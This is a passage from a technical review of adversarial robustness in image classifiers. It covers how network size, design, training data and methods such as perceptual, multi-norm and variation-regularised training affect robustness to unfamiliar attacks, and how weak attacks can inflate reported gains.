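| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 57.82% | 23.09% | 27.98% |

The largest WideResNet scores 3.9 points higher on the leaderboard than the smallest. Its robust accuracy is 2.9 points higher on shifted images and 0.3 points higher under new attacks. Each leaderboard point therefore corresponds to a gain of 0.73 points on shifted images and 0.07 points under new attacks, compared with 0.71 and 0.47 in the lines fitted to all the CIFAR-10 L-infinity networks.

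Resistance to some of the new attacks probably fell. One of the six is an L-infinity attack at 12/255, against which networks usually gain 0.96 points for each point gained on the leaderboard. If the WideResNets improved at that rate, this attack alone would have raised the six-attack average by 0.6 points, so the average over the other five must have dropped by about 0.4 points.

The ImageNet families show the same pattern, but milder. The rates for new attacks are 0.30 for the ResNets and 0.22 for the ConvNeXts, compared with a slope of about 0.56 for the fitted ImageNet line. In all three families, every increase in size puts the network further below the line. Li and colleagues write that scaling "dramatically impairs" effective robustness under new attacks, but the largest network in each family is slightly more robust to those attacks than the smallest.

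Nine networks, apparently with one training run each, are weak evidence for a general claim about size. The ConvNeXts also differed in training length, with 50 passes over the data for the small version, 250 for the base and 100 for the large. When Singh and colleagues extended the training of a ConvNeXt-B from 50 to 250 passes, its L-infinity score rose by 1.8 points but its L2 and L1 scores fell by 0.9 and 1.4. Longer training may therefore explain some of the shortfall that looks like an effect of size.

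CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2 don't show the shortfall. Rebuffi's team also trained the two smaller WideResNet sizes for L2. The larger of the two has an L2 score 1.6 points higher and an average under six new attacks 1.3 points higher, a rate of 0.77. For their L-infinity networks of the same sizes, the rate is 0.14. Wang's larger L2 network gains 1.3 points in L2 and 1.6 under new attacks over the smaller one. These gains are small, and the six attacks used on L2 networks differ slightly from those used on L-infinity networks, but larger CIFAR-10 networks can resist unfamiliar attacks better.

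### Scaling laws and the ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how network size and training data work together. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of seven different qualities. One of the curves they fitted to the networks' test loss is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+q)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+q)^{\epsilon}.$$

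Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $q$ is the generator's FID score, which measures how much its images differ statistically from real ones and is zero for a perfect generator. The other letters are fitted constants.

A larger network shrinks only the first term, so with a fixed training set the second term remains and the gains from size eventually run out. Similarly, the larger of the two biggest WideResNets above has 149 million more parameters than the other but scores only half a point higher on the leaderboard. According to the fit, the best way to use ten times as much computation is to make the network about 3.0 times as large and train it on about 3.3 times as many images.

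By this standard, Wang's WideResNet-70-16 was too large for the computation spent on it. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-82-8 that has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and scores 71.59% instead of 70.69%. They also estimate that halving a network's size from the optimum requires only about 10% more training. A developer who worries that gains from larger networks carry over poorly to new attacks could therefore raise the leaderboard score by using more data instead. It is unknown whether the smaller network resists other attacks better, because the team's main experiments use only L-infinity attacks at 8/255.

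Even if $N$ and $D$ grow without limit and the generator is perfect, the loss doesn't fall below $E$, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With one of the best existing generators, the remaining loss is 0.56 instead of 0.48, so the maximum robust accuracy is lower. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also found that making models larger does not make them proportionately more robust.

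If people also misread some attacked images, that would explain such a ceiling. Bartoldson's three human labellers were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images that had fooled the network than on the clean versions. The network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer on 39% of the 727 attacked images that the team judged invalid. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. In preliminary results, the team also found that attacks during training produce invalid images, so networks may be learning from some wrong labels.

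The close match between the fitted ceiling and the human estimate may be partly luck. The curve extends about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run, and the team fitted it to results from an attack that gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack's. Both estimates still suggest that developers can gain at most about 17 more points at 8/255 before they reach images whose labels are wrong. If all 17 came from larger networks at the WideResNet rates, accuracy would rise by about 12 points on shifted images and 1 point under the six new attacks. At the rate for the whole collection, the gain under new attacks would be about 8 points.

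### Different types of network

Li and colleagues also compared four network designs that another team had trained on ImageNet for L-infinity robustness. ViT-B is a plain vision transformer. Swin-B is a transformer that relates image patches mainly within local windows.

| Network | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Six new attacks | Distance from the line, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 43.62% | 14.13% | 17.23% | −3.5 |
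| ViT-B | 45.90% | 18.01% | 22.95% | +1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.02% | 21.74% | 26.97% | −0.6 |
| Swin-B | 56.26% | 21.45% | 27.02% | −0.7 |

ViT-B leads ResNet-152 by 2.3 points on the leaderboard test, 3.9 on shifted images and 5.7 under new attacks. The fitted line predicts a lead of only 1.3 points under new attacks. Much of the difference between the actual and predicted leads comes from ResNet-152, which does unusually badly for its leaderboard score (the smaller ResNet-50 is only half a point below the line). ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B are more robust than ViT-B on all three measures, so a user who followed the ranking would still pick a better network than ViT-B here.

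Transformers have a similar advantage on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues compared a ViT-B with a WideResNet-34-10 using six kinds of data augmentation. With every kind, the ViT-B scored 4 to 8 points lower on the leaderboard test but 1 to 3 points higher under new attacks.

Redesigning a network for leaderboard robustness doesn't seem to have this benefit. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang et al., 2023) introduces residual networks that reach 63.7% under AutoAttack with half the parameters of comparable WideResNets. In *OODRobustBench*, one network from this family ranks eighth on the leaderboard test and twelfth on Li and colleagues' average of results on shifted images and under new attacks.

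### A small change to the first layers

Singh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced the "patch stem" at the start of the network with a "convolutional stem". The patch stem, used in many modern networks, cuts the image into separate square patches, 16 pixels wide in a ViT and 4 in a ConvNeXt, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A convolutional stem instead shrinks the image gradually with a few layers of small, overlapping filters. In a small ConvNeXt, the change adds 0.1% to the parameters and 2.9% to the computation.

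The ImageNet networks were trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack in L-infinity at 4/255, L2 at 2 and L1 at 75. The isotropic ConvNeXt in the table uses convolutions but processes patches as a ViT does.

| Network | Stem | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
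| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 44.2% | 36.6% | 14.9% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 45.9% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| ViT-S | Patch | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S | Convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

The ConvNeXt-T gains 0.9 points in L-infinity, the norm it was trained against, and about 10 points in each of the other two norms. The change might not seem worthwhile to someone who looked only at the L-infinity score.

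The stem also determines whether other improvements carry over. Adding strong data augmentation to the ConvNeXt-T raised its L-infinity score by about 5 points with either stem. The L2 and L1 scores rose by 5.4 and 4.9 points with the convolutional stem but fell by 4.3 and 4.0 points with the patch stem. The conversion rate for the same change was about +1 in one network and −0.9 in the other, so a rate measured on one design may not hold for another.

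Singh and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility is that a patch stem has separate weights for every position in the patch, which makes it easier for a few positions to develop the peaks of sensitivity that an L1 attacker exploits.

### Size and robustness in other norms

The tests by Singh and colleagues also show how network size affects robustness to L2 and L1 attacks, without the warps and colour changes that make up much of the six-attack average. For each pair of ImageNet networks in the table, the same team trained both networks with the same number of passes over the data and the same number of attack steps. The entries are gains in points.

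| From smaller to larger network | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to Wide-ResNet-50-2 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +0.7 |
| XCiT-S12 to XCiT-L12 | +5.8 | +3.2 | +1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B, patch stem | +2.0 | +4.7 | +4.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | +2.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| ViT-M to ViT-B, patch stem | +2.8 | +3.1 | +3.9 |
| ViT-M to ViT-B, convolutional stem | +3.8 | +3.8 | +3.1 |

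XCiT is another transformer design. Five of the six larger networks improve in all three norms, and both ViT pairs gain about a point in L2 for each point in L-infinity. Each score comes from 5,000 images and has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the small losses in the fourth row may be due to chance. The rates of gain vary too much between designs for one figure to describe the effect of size, but the L2 rates are clearly not usually near zero.

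In these tests, a network's design matters more than its size. After 250 training epochs, Singh's ViT-B with a convolutional stem scores 1.5 points lower than the matching ConvNeXt-B against L-infinity attacks, but 7.2 points higher against L2 attacks and 8.7 points higher against L1 attacks.

### Training on a billion images

The largest reported gains against attacks in norms not used in training come from AdvXL, a method that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained vision transformers with up to a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Captions replace class labels, and the network is trained to give an attacked image a representation close to the one a fixed text network gives its caption. To save computation, most of the training uses small images and attacks of one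 or two steps. A short final phase uses larger images and three steps.

The billion-parameter ViT-g was trained only against L-infinity attacks. Its robust accuracy is 71.0% in L-infinity, 70.4% in L2 and 46.7% in L1. The previous best scores for L-infinity-trained networks were 59.6%, 56.2% and 33.8%, so its lead is larger in L2 (14.2 points) and L1 (12.9 points) than in L-infinity (11.4 points).

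Image size complicates the comparison. If an attacker spreads a fixed L2 budget evenly over an $s \times s$ image, the change to each value is proportional to $1/s$. For an L1 budget, it is proportional to $1/s^2$. AdvXL's last training phase used images 336 pixels wide, and its tests presumably did too, while the usual width is 224. At 336 pixels, an evenly spread L2 budget changes each value by two thirds as much as at 224, and an L1 budget by four ninths as much.

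This effect is large in practice. When the same ConvNeXt-L classified images at 320 pixels instead of 224, its L2 score rose from 47.0% to 56.2% and its L1 score from 22.2% to 33.8%, but its L-infinity score rose by only 1.7 points. Singh and colleagues found that the L2 gains from larger images almost disappear if the budget grows in proportion to the image's side length.

The previous best L2 and L1 scores come from that ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels, so image size can't explain AdvXL's lead over it. But the two networks have different designs, and ViTs already do better in L2 and L1. Comparing two ViTs removes the difference in design, but then the image sizes differ. AdvXL's ViT-H, the next size below ViT-g, leads Singh's ViT-B by 15.1 points in L-infinity, 13.5 in L2 and 13.9 in L1, but Singh's team tested on smaller images, at 224 pixels. If larger images help a ViT as much as they helped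 the ConvNeXt-L, about 13 points of the lead in L-infinity, 4 in L2 and 2 in L1 could be due to scale. This rough correction would put the conversion rate to L2 at about 0.3, close to the 0.36 for L-infinity networks on CIFAR-10.

AdvXL's two largest networks share their training data and image sizes. The larger one scores 1.2 points higher against L-infinity attacks, 0.6 against L2 and 0.7 against L1.

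### Choosing a pre-trained network

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers many more designs at a smaller scale. It starts from 40 pre-trained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters and adapts each to six image datasets, using two training losses and three ways of updating the network, for a total of 1,440 configurations. All adversarial training uses L-infinity attacks at 4/255. The tests use clean images, L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and common corruptions.

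Convolutional networks pre-trained on large labelled datasets often did best, ahead of purely attention-based ones. Adversarially pre-trained networks did best when little computation was available to adapt them, but this advantage was not much greater in larger networks.

The better results for convolutional networks in the 2025 study need not contradict Singh's results for ViTs, because the two studies make different comparisons. Singh and colleagues show that a ViT has more L2 and L1 robustness than a ConvNeXt with a similar L-infinity score. The 2025 study compares accuracy directly, so a design can rank higher because it is more accurate on everything, including the training attack. That study also adapts networks to small datasets, where a ViT may be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to norms.

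### Scale, data or dataset

The rate of 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and AdvXL's double-digit gains differ partly because the researchers measured different things. The six-attack average includes three attacks against which L-infinity progress rarely helps, and AdvXL's tests include no similar attacks. Larger ImageNet networks also gain little on that average.

The choice of budgets makes ImageNet look better in L1. If the decision boundary is flat, a network that withstands L-infinity attacks with budget $\varepsilon_\infty$ also withstands L1 attacks with budget $\varepsilon_1$ whenever

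$$\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_\infty} \ge \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

The left-hand side cannot exceed the number of input values. With the usual budgets, the right-hand side is 382 on CIFAR-10, an eighth of the 3,072 values. On ImageNet it is 4,781, about a thirtieth of the 150,528 values at 224 pixels. An ImageNet network can therefore have much more uneven sensitivity and still pass the L1 test. This may partly explain why many of Singh's networks score above 20% in L1, while none of the eleven CIFAR-10 networks from *Adversarial Frontiers* exceeds 16.5%. The corresponding requirements for L2 are nearly equal on the two datasets, so budgets don't explain the L2 results.

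Singh and colleagues saw no additional benefit from starting adversarial training with networks that had undergone ordinary training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images as standard ImageNet. More data did help in AdvXL, which runs the adversarial training itself on the larger collection. Replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K, with the same number of training samples, raised a ViT-L's L-infinity score by 1.4 points. Increasing the network's size also helped more with the larger dataset. Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points on ImageNet alone and 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K.

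These separate comparisons use only an L-infinity attack. Wang, Li and colleagues report L2 and L1 scores only for their two largest networks, both trained on DataComp-1B, so the scores do not show whether training on a billion varied photographs makes robustness more general or only increases it. Running the L2 and L1 attacks on the smaller AdvXL networks, all at the same image size, would answer this without new training.

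## Training methods aimed at other threats

Some training methods target threats that the leaderboard doesn't test, such as warps and L1 attacks. If a method improves robustness to these threats while its L-infinity score stays level or falls, the leaderboard can't be measuring a single, general kind of robustness. Several methods do this, but the largest reported gains are the most likely to have been inflated by testing with weak attacks.

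### Limiting how far an attack can move the outputs

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, consider a network that trains against one set of changes, $S$, and then faces a larger set, $T$. For a network with outputs $h$, they define the variation over a set of changes $N$ as

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2 .$$

$V(h,T)$ is the greatest distance between two outputs that an attacker limited to the changes in $T$ can produce from one image, averaged over images. The loss under $T$ provably exceeds the loss under $S$ by at most a constant times $V(h,T)$, so it can't be much higher if the changes in $T$ barely move the outputs.

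The developer doesn't know $T$, so training penalises the variation over $S$ instead:

$$\min_f \frac1n\sum_i\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

Variation regularisation helps only if low variation over $S$ leads to low variation over $T$. Dai and colleagues prove such a link for linear functions and norm-bounded changes. Their measurements on ResNet-18s suggest that it also holds for real networks in L-infinity and L2, but neither the proof nor the measurements cover warps.

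The table shows their CIFAR-10 networks trained for L-infinity. In the last four columns, an image counts only if it also withstands the 8/255 attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 12/255 | L2, 1.0 | StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, regularised | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
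| WideResNet-28-10, plain | 85.9% | 49.9% | 28.7% | 20.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, regularised | 72.7% | 49.9% | 35.1% | 22.3% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

On the WideResNet, accuracy under StAdv, the warping attack, rises by 23 points, while the leaderboard score rises by less than a tenth of a point, so a ranking at 8/255 would place the two networks about level. The table omits ReColor, the recolouring attack, because on each of these networks it broke only images that the L-infinity attack had already broken. This is consistent with the close relationship between those two threats in the larger collection.

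Clean accuracy falls by 13 points, far more than a developer would accept if warps were unlikely. Accuracy also falls on shifted images. Li and colleagues found that a regularised network recognised 56.1% of them without an attack, compared with 68.1% for a plainly trained network. Under L-infinity attack, the two networks were about equal, at 31.8% and 31.6%.

### Training against perceptual distance

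In 2021, Laidlaw and colleagues introduced perceptual adversarial training, which replaces the norm in adversarial training with LPIPS, the perceptual distance that limits the PPGD and LPA attacks. One version computes this distance with a separate AlexNet, and another uses the features of the network being trained.

Li and colleagues compared both versions with networks trained against other threats. The "two norm attacks" are L-infinity at 12/255 and L2 at 0.5, and the "four other attacks" are ReColor, StAdv, PPGD and LPA. The first and last networks are ResNet-18s and the others are ResNet-50s.

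| Trained against | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, ordinary images | L-infinity, shifted images | Two norm attacks | Four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.4% | 49.4% | 30.2% | 45.5% | 19.1% |
| ReColor | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.6% | 16.8% | 33.1% | 48.4% |
| LPIPS from own features | 82.4% | 30.4% | 16.8% | 36.6% | 32.1% |
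| LPIPS from AlexNet, regularised | 72.5% | 29.4% | 17.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% |
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 22.4% | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| Four attacks, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.6% | 13.1% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| Four attacks, one at random | 85.2% | 22.1% | 10.5% | 31.0% | 12.7% |
| Several attacks with REx | 78.0% | 43.3% | 26.2% | 40.4% | 19.0% |

The AlexNet version would rank near the bottom of the leaderboard, 21 points below the plain L-infinity network. But it averages 43.3% over all six attacks, compared with 35.8% for the far larger WideResNet-70-16, which ranks first on L-infinity in the same study.

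Part of that lead is unsurprising because PPGD and LPA use the distance that the network trained against. StAdv is a fairer test, and Dai and colleagues quote a score of 64.5% under it for the same method. The line fitted to L-infinity networks predicts about 9% under StAdv even for the current leaderboard leader. Under ReColor, the leader does better, with a predicted 88% compared with 67.5% for the perceptual network.

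Adding variation regularisation to perceptual training further raises the average score over the four attacks, though by less than Dai and colleagues report. They took the scores for plain perceptual training from Laidlaw's paper, which average 42.1%, so regularisation appears to add 13 points. Li and colleagues attacked both networks themselves and measured a gain of 6.6 points.

Training against a narrow threat helps much less. The network trained on StAdv has almost no L-infinity robustness. Its accuracy averages 9.5% across StAdv and three other attacks, so its accuracy under StAdv itself is at most 38%.

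### Three methods far above the fitted line

Perceptual training loses L-infinity robustness, but three other methods appear to keep it and still do far better under new attacks than their leaderboard scores predict.

Hypersphere embedding changes a network's last layer. Ordinarily, the score for class $l$ is $W_l^\top z = \|W_l\|\|z\|\cos\theta_l$, where $z$ is the network's feature vector for the image and $W_l$ is the weight vector for the class. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, divide both vectors by their lengths, so only the cosine remains. Lengthening $z$ never changes which class scores highest, so removing its length makes the training attack concentrate on the angle, which can change the class. During training, they also multiply the cosines by 15 and subtract a margin of 0.2 from the cosine of the correct class, which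 pushes the network to score that class clearly above the others. At test time, the network outputs the cosines without the scaling or margin.

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) use margin maximisation, which trains the network to increase each image's margin, or distance to the decision boundary. They show that lowering the loss at the end of the shortest change that fools the network increases this distance. The size of that change sets each image's training budget, replacing the fixed 8/255.

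Adaptive smoothing combines two finished networks, an accurate one with class probabilities $g_i$ and a robust one with probabilities $h_i$. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) describes the basic mixture, whose outputs are

$$z_i(x) = \log\big((1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x)\big).$$

Even if an attacker makes the accurate network certain of a wrong class, the mixture still outputs the robust network's answer if the robust network gives that answer a probability at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ higher than any other class. This margin is 0.25 for α = 0.8. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai et al., 2023) adds a small mixing network that chooses α for each image.

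Li and colleagues paired these methods and variation regularisation with plainly trained networks. The last column gives the distance from the fitted line for new attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | L-infinity, ordinary images | L-infinity, shifted images | Six new attacks | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.5% | 52.4% | 31.6% | 26.5% | −2.8 |
| Variation regularisation | 72.7% | 49.9% | 31.8% | 34.7% | +6.6 |
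| Plain | 85.3% | 53.5% | 32.1% | 27.9% | −1.9 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.1% | 53.8% | 32.5% | 46.2% | +16.2 |
| Plain | 80.4% | 39.0% | 22.2% | 21.8% | −1.3 |
| Margin maximisation | 84.4% | 41.9% | 24.7% | 35.1% | +10.7 |
| Plain, extra photographs | 91.1% | 66.0% | 42.6% | 34.0% | −1.7 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.2% | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | +9.4 |

The hypersphere network ranks 70th on the leaderboard test but third when Li and colleagues average its results on shifted images and under new attacks. Its higher rank comes entirely from the new attacks. On shifted images it scores 0.4 points higher than the plain network, and in Pang's tests it recognised 77.3% of corrupted images without an attack, compared with 77.2% for plain adversarial training.

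### Weak attacks or real gains

An attack can fail because a network is robust to it, or because the network's outputs interfere with the attack's search. The second may be true of the hypersphere network. With ten classes and cosines between −1 and 1, it can't assign any class a probability above 45%, however clear the picture.

Low confidence matters because of how the usual attack chooses its direction. Pang and colleagues derive the gradient of the standard loss for an image of class $y$ as

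$$-\sum_{l\neq y} p_l\,\nabla(z_y - z_l),$$

where $z_l$ is the output for class $l$ and $p_l$ its probability. Each wrong class pulls the attack towards itself with weight $p_l$. Take an invented case where the nearest wrong class has a cosine of 0.3 and the other eight have 0. With bare cosines, the nearest class has only 14% of the total weight, so the attack tries to move towards nine classes at once. Multiplying the outputs by 15 raises that share to 92% without changing a single prediction.

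Pang and colleagues tested this on their own network. It had 57.6% robust accuracy in L-infinity under 500 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent, six points more than plain adversarial training. When they put the factor of 15 and the margin back into the attack's loss, its accuracy fell to 52.5% and its lead shrank to 0.9 points, so five sixths of the apparent gain came from a badly scaled attack. AutoAttack gives 53.2% for the same design.

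These checks cover only L-infinity, and the gain under new attacks is three times as large. The lines fitted to other networks predict that a network with this leaderboard score withstands about 34% of attacks at 12/255 and 63% in L2. Even if the hypersphere network did exactly that, and ReColor never fooled it on an image it recognises, it would need to average about 32% under StAdv, PPGD and LPA to reach 46.2% over all six attacks. The lines predict 5% for those three. It would be remarkable if normalising the last layer of an L-infinity network caused such a jump. Li and colleagues ran these attacks with settings from earlier papers, which were not chosen for outputs this small. LPA seems especially likely to be weakened, because it balances the loss against a penalty for exceeding the perceptual budget, and smaller outputs give the penalty more weight.

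Two results cast doubt on whether margin maximisation makes networks generally robust. The L-infinity network trained this way was one of two that looked slightly too robust under MM5, the study's fast attack, until Li and colleagues used a stronger one. They also tested a network trained by the same method for L2, which averages 16.5% under new attacks, the lowest of the 19 L2 networks they list. If the method made networks generally robust, the L2 network should benefit too.

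Adaptive smoothing raises a different problem, because its score may overstate its robustness. Its accurate half is an ordinary network with almost no robustness on its own, yet the mixture scores 10.9 points higher under new attacks than Wang's WideResNet-70-16, which has the same design as the robust half. The two networks might really be harder to fool together. But when the accurate network is nearly certain of an answer, its probabilities barely respond to small changes in the image, so an attacker gets little information about how to mislead it. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* also bases its choice to mix probabilities partly on a comparison under a ten-step attack, which is weak enough that a formula could do well merely by slowing the attack's search.

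Two small experiments would settle most of this. A researcher could multiply the hypersphere embedding model's outputs by 15 and rerun StAdv, PPGD and LPA. For adaptive smoothing, they could attack the robust half alone and then test the full mixture on the altered images. Separate scores for each attack would also help, since Li and colleagues give only the six-attack average for these three methods. Until then, the distances of 9 to 16 points above the line are better read as upper estimates.

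The evidence for variation regularisation is stronger, but not conclusive. In its main experiments the penalty acts on the final outputs. Halving all the outputs would halve the penalty without changing any prediction, so the network may learn smaller outputs as well as steadier ones. AutoAttack includes a loss that such scaling doesn't affect, so the gain of about six points at 12/255 is probably real, but the larger gain under StAdv was measured with only one attack program.

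### Training on several norms at once

A developer who knows which norms to expect can train against all of them. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies that both attack each training image separately in every norm. The "max" strategy trains on the attacked image that raises the loss most, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

Maini and colleagues objected that each of these attacks knows only its own norm. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) builds one attack out of all three. From the current change $\delta^{(t)}$, it tries a step $v_p$ in each norm $p$, projects the result into that norm's budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss:

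$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L\big(f(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}),y\big).$$

The ResNet-18s were trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 0.03 in L-infinity (slightly less than 8/255), 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, and attacked on 1,000 test images. The last column counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

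| Trained against | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

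MSD lowers accuracy under L-infinity attack by 2.7 points and clean accuracy by 2.2, but it triples accuracy against an attacker who can choose the norm, from 15.6% to 47.0%. The other two strategies lose 6 to 8 points under L-infinity attack and gain less against that attacker. As in Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 tests, there is only a mild trade-off between robustness to different norms.

The L1 network is another defence that looked more robust than it was because the attack was weak. It resisted the L1 version of projected gradient descent reasonably well, but attacks that use only the predicted class reduced its accuracy to 7.9%. The max and avg networks had the same weakness on MNIST.

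Stronger tests suggest that training against several threats can lower L-infinity robustness by more than 2.7 points. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, a three-norm network by Maini's team has 35.5% L-infinity robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about 15 points less than a plain L-infinity network from 2019. Adding threats other than norms can lower it further. Networks that Li and colleagues tested, trained on L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColor together, score between 22.1% and 39.9% in L-infinity, compared with 49.4% for plain L-infinity training. They average only 12.7% to 30.2% on the "four other attacks", although their training included two of them. Perceptual training scores higher on those attacks without using any of them in training.

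### Quick fine-tuning and recent work

Training a network from scratch against several attacks takes a lot of computation, so Croce and Hein proposed fine-tuning one that is already robust in a single norm. Their method, E-AT, relies on their result that robustness in both L1 and L-infinity implies much of the robustness in the norms between them. It therefore trains only on L1 and L-infinity, using one of the two for each batch of images and more often choosing the one in which the network is less robust.

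*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (ACM Multimedia, November 2026) extends fine-tuning to 21 attacks: three norms, PPGD, and 17 others such as snow, fog and whirlpool distortions. At each step, the method picks one attack, favouring those with high scores and those it has rarely tried. An attack's score is the recent fall in the network's loss under that attack, adjusted up or down for the effect on its losses under the others.

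Fine-tuning an L-infinity network on 21 attacks for ten passes over CIFAR-10 raised its average accuracy from 31.1% to 52.9% across the three norms, and from 35.9% to 50.7% across the other 18 attacks. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82.9% to 85.3%. On the same two averages, E-AT adapted to the 21 attacks reached 52.9% and 50.1%, and picking attacks at random reached 53.8% and 49.0%. The choice of method therefore matters much less than training on these attacks at all. Computing all 21 attacks at every step raised either average by at most about a point and took twenty times as long.

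None of the 21 attacks is new to the finished network, so the experiment doesn't test whether robustness carries over to unfamiliar threats. It also gives no separate L-infinity score for the finished network, so any loss on the leaderboard test is unknown. However, the average over the norms fell slightly but steadily as more of the other attacks were added to the training.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, report that adding L2 training does not reduce L-infinity robustness. They train two copies of a network side by side, one against L-infinity and one against L2, and keep a running average of both copies' parameters. Late in training, both copies periodically restart from that average. Under AutoAttack, the resulting WideResNet-32-10 has 53.3% robust accuracy in L-infinity and 68.1% in L2, compared with 46.1% and 54.0% for their plainly trained L-infinity network. That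 baseline is weak, though. Li and colleagues measured 52.4% in L-infinity for a plainly trained WideResNet-34-10, so the results show only that the method keeps L-infinity robustness at about the usual level and adds L2 robustness. With the smaller ResNet-18, L-infinity robustness falls slightly short of the usual level, at 46.2% against 49.4% for the plainly trained ResNet-18 in Li's table.

E-AT did badly in the same tests, scoring 35.0% against L-infinity attacks and 55.7% against L2 attacks on a ResNet-18. Wang's team trained the network from scratch with E-AT instead of fine-tuning a robust one, and did not test L1 attacks, against which E-AT should help most.

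### Several attacks plus a method for distribution shift

Multi-norm training handles several attacks and other methods handle unfamiliar images, so combining the two might make a model robust to both. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this in 2023 with MSD+REx. REx (risk extrapolation) is a method for distribution shift that trains on several groups of data and penalises differences in loss between them. MSD+REx treats each type of attack as one group.

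In tests by Li and colleagues, training with the penalty gave worse results under both kinds of shift than plain adversarial training of the same network design. Robust accuracy fell from 30.2% to 26.2% on shifted images and from 27.9% to 26.1% under the six new attacks. The leaderboard score fell by 6.1 points, which at the usual conversion rates would by itself lower robust accuracy by about 4.3 points on shifted images and 2.9 points under new attacks. The penalty therefore seems to have made the network less robust in general, without reducing how much of its robustness carries over.

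One reason for the failure may be that a network learns little about differences between photographs from differences between attacks. Li and colleagues suggest using sets of images, instead of attacks, as the groups for REx. None of their six attacks is in L1, where multi-norm training brings its largest gains, so the test may understate the method's benefits.

### Cause and correlation

*Generalist++* compares two versions of a WideResNet, each made by averaging two copies. The first copy trains on L-infinity attacks in both versions, while the second trains on clean images in one version and L2 attacks in the other. The design and the averaging method are also the same, so the comparison isolates cause better than any fitted line. Switching the second copy from clean images to L2 attacks raises L2 robustness by 9.1 points, from 59.0% to 68.1%, and L-infinity robustness by 0.4 points. Clean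 accuracy falls by 2.9 points, so better recognition can't explain the gain.

Across hundreds of L-infinity networks, L2 robustness rises by 0.36 points for each point of L-infinity robustness. In this experiment it rises by more than twenty points because the threat used in training changed. Perceptual training also shows that networks can withstand warps, so the poor correlation between leaderboard scores and warp resistance does not mean that warps are too hard to resist.

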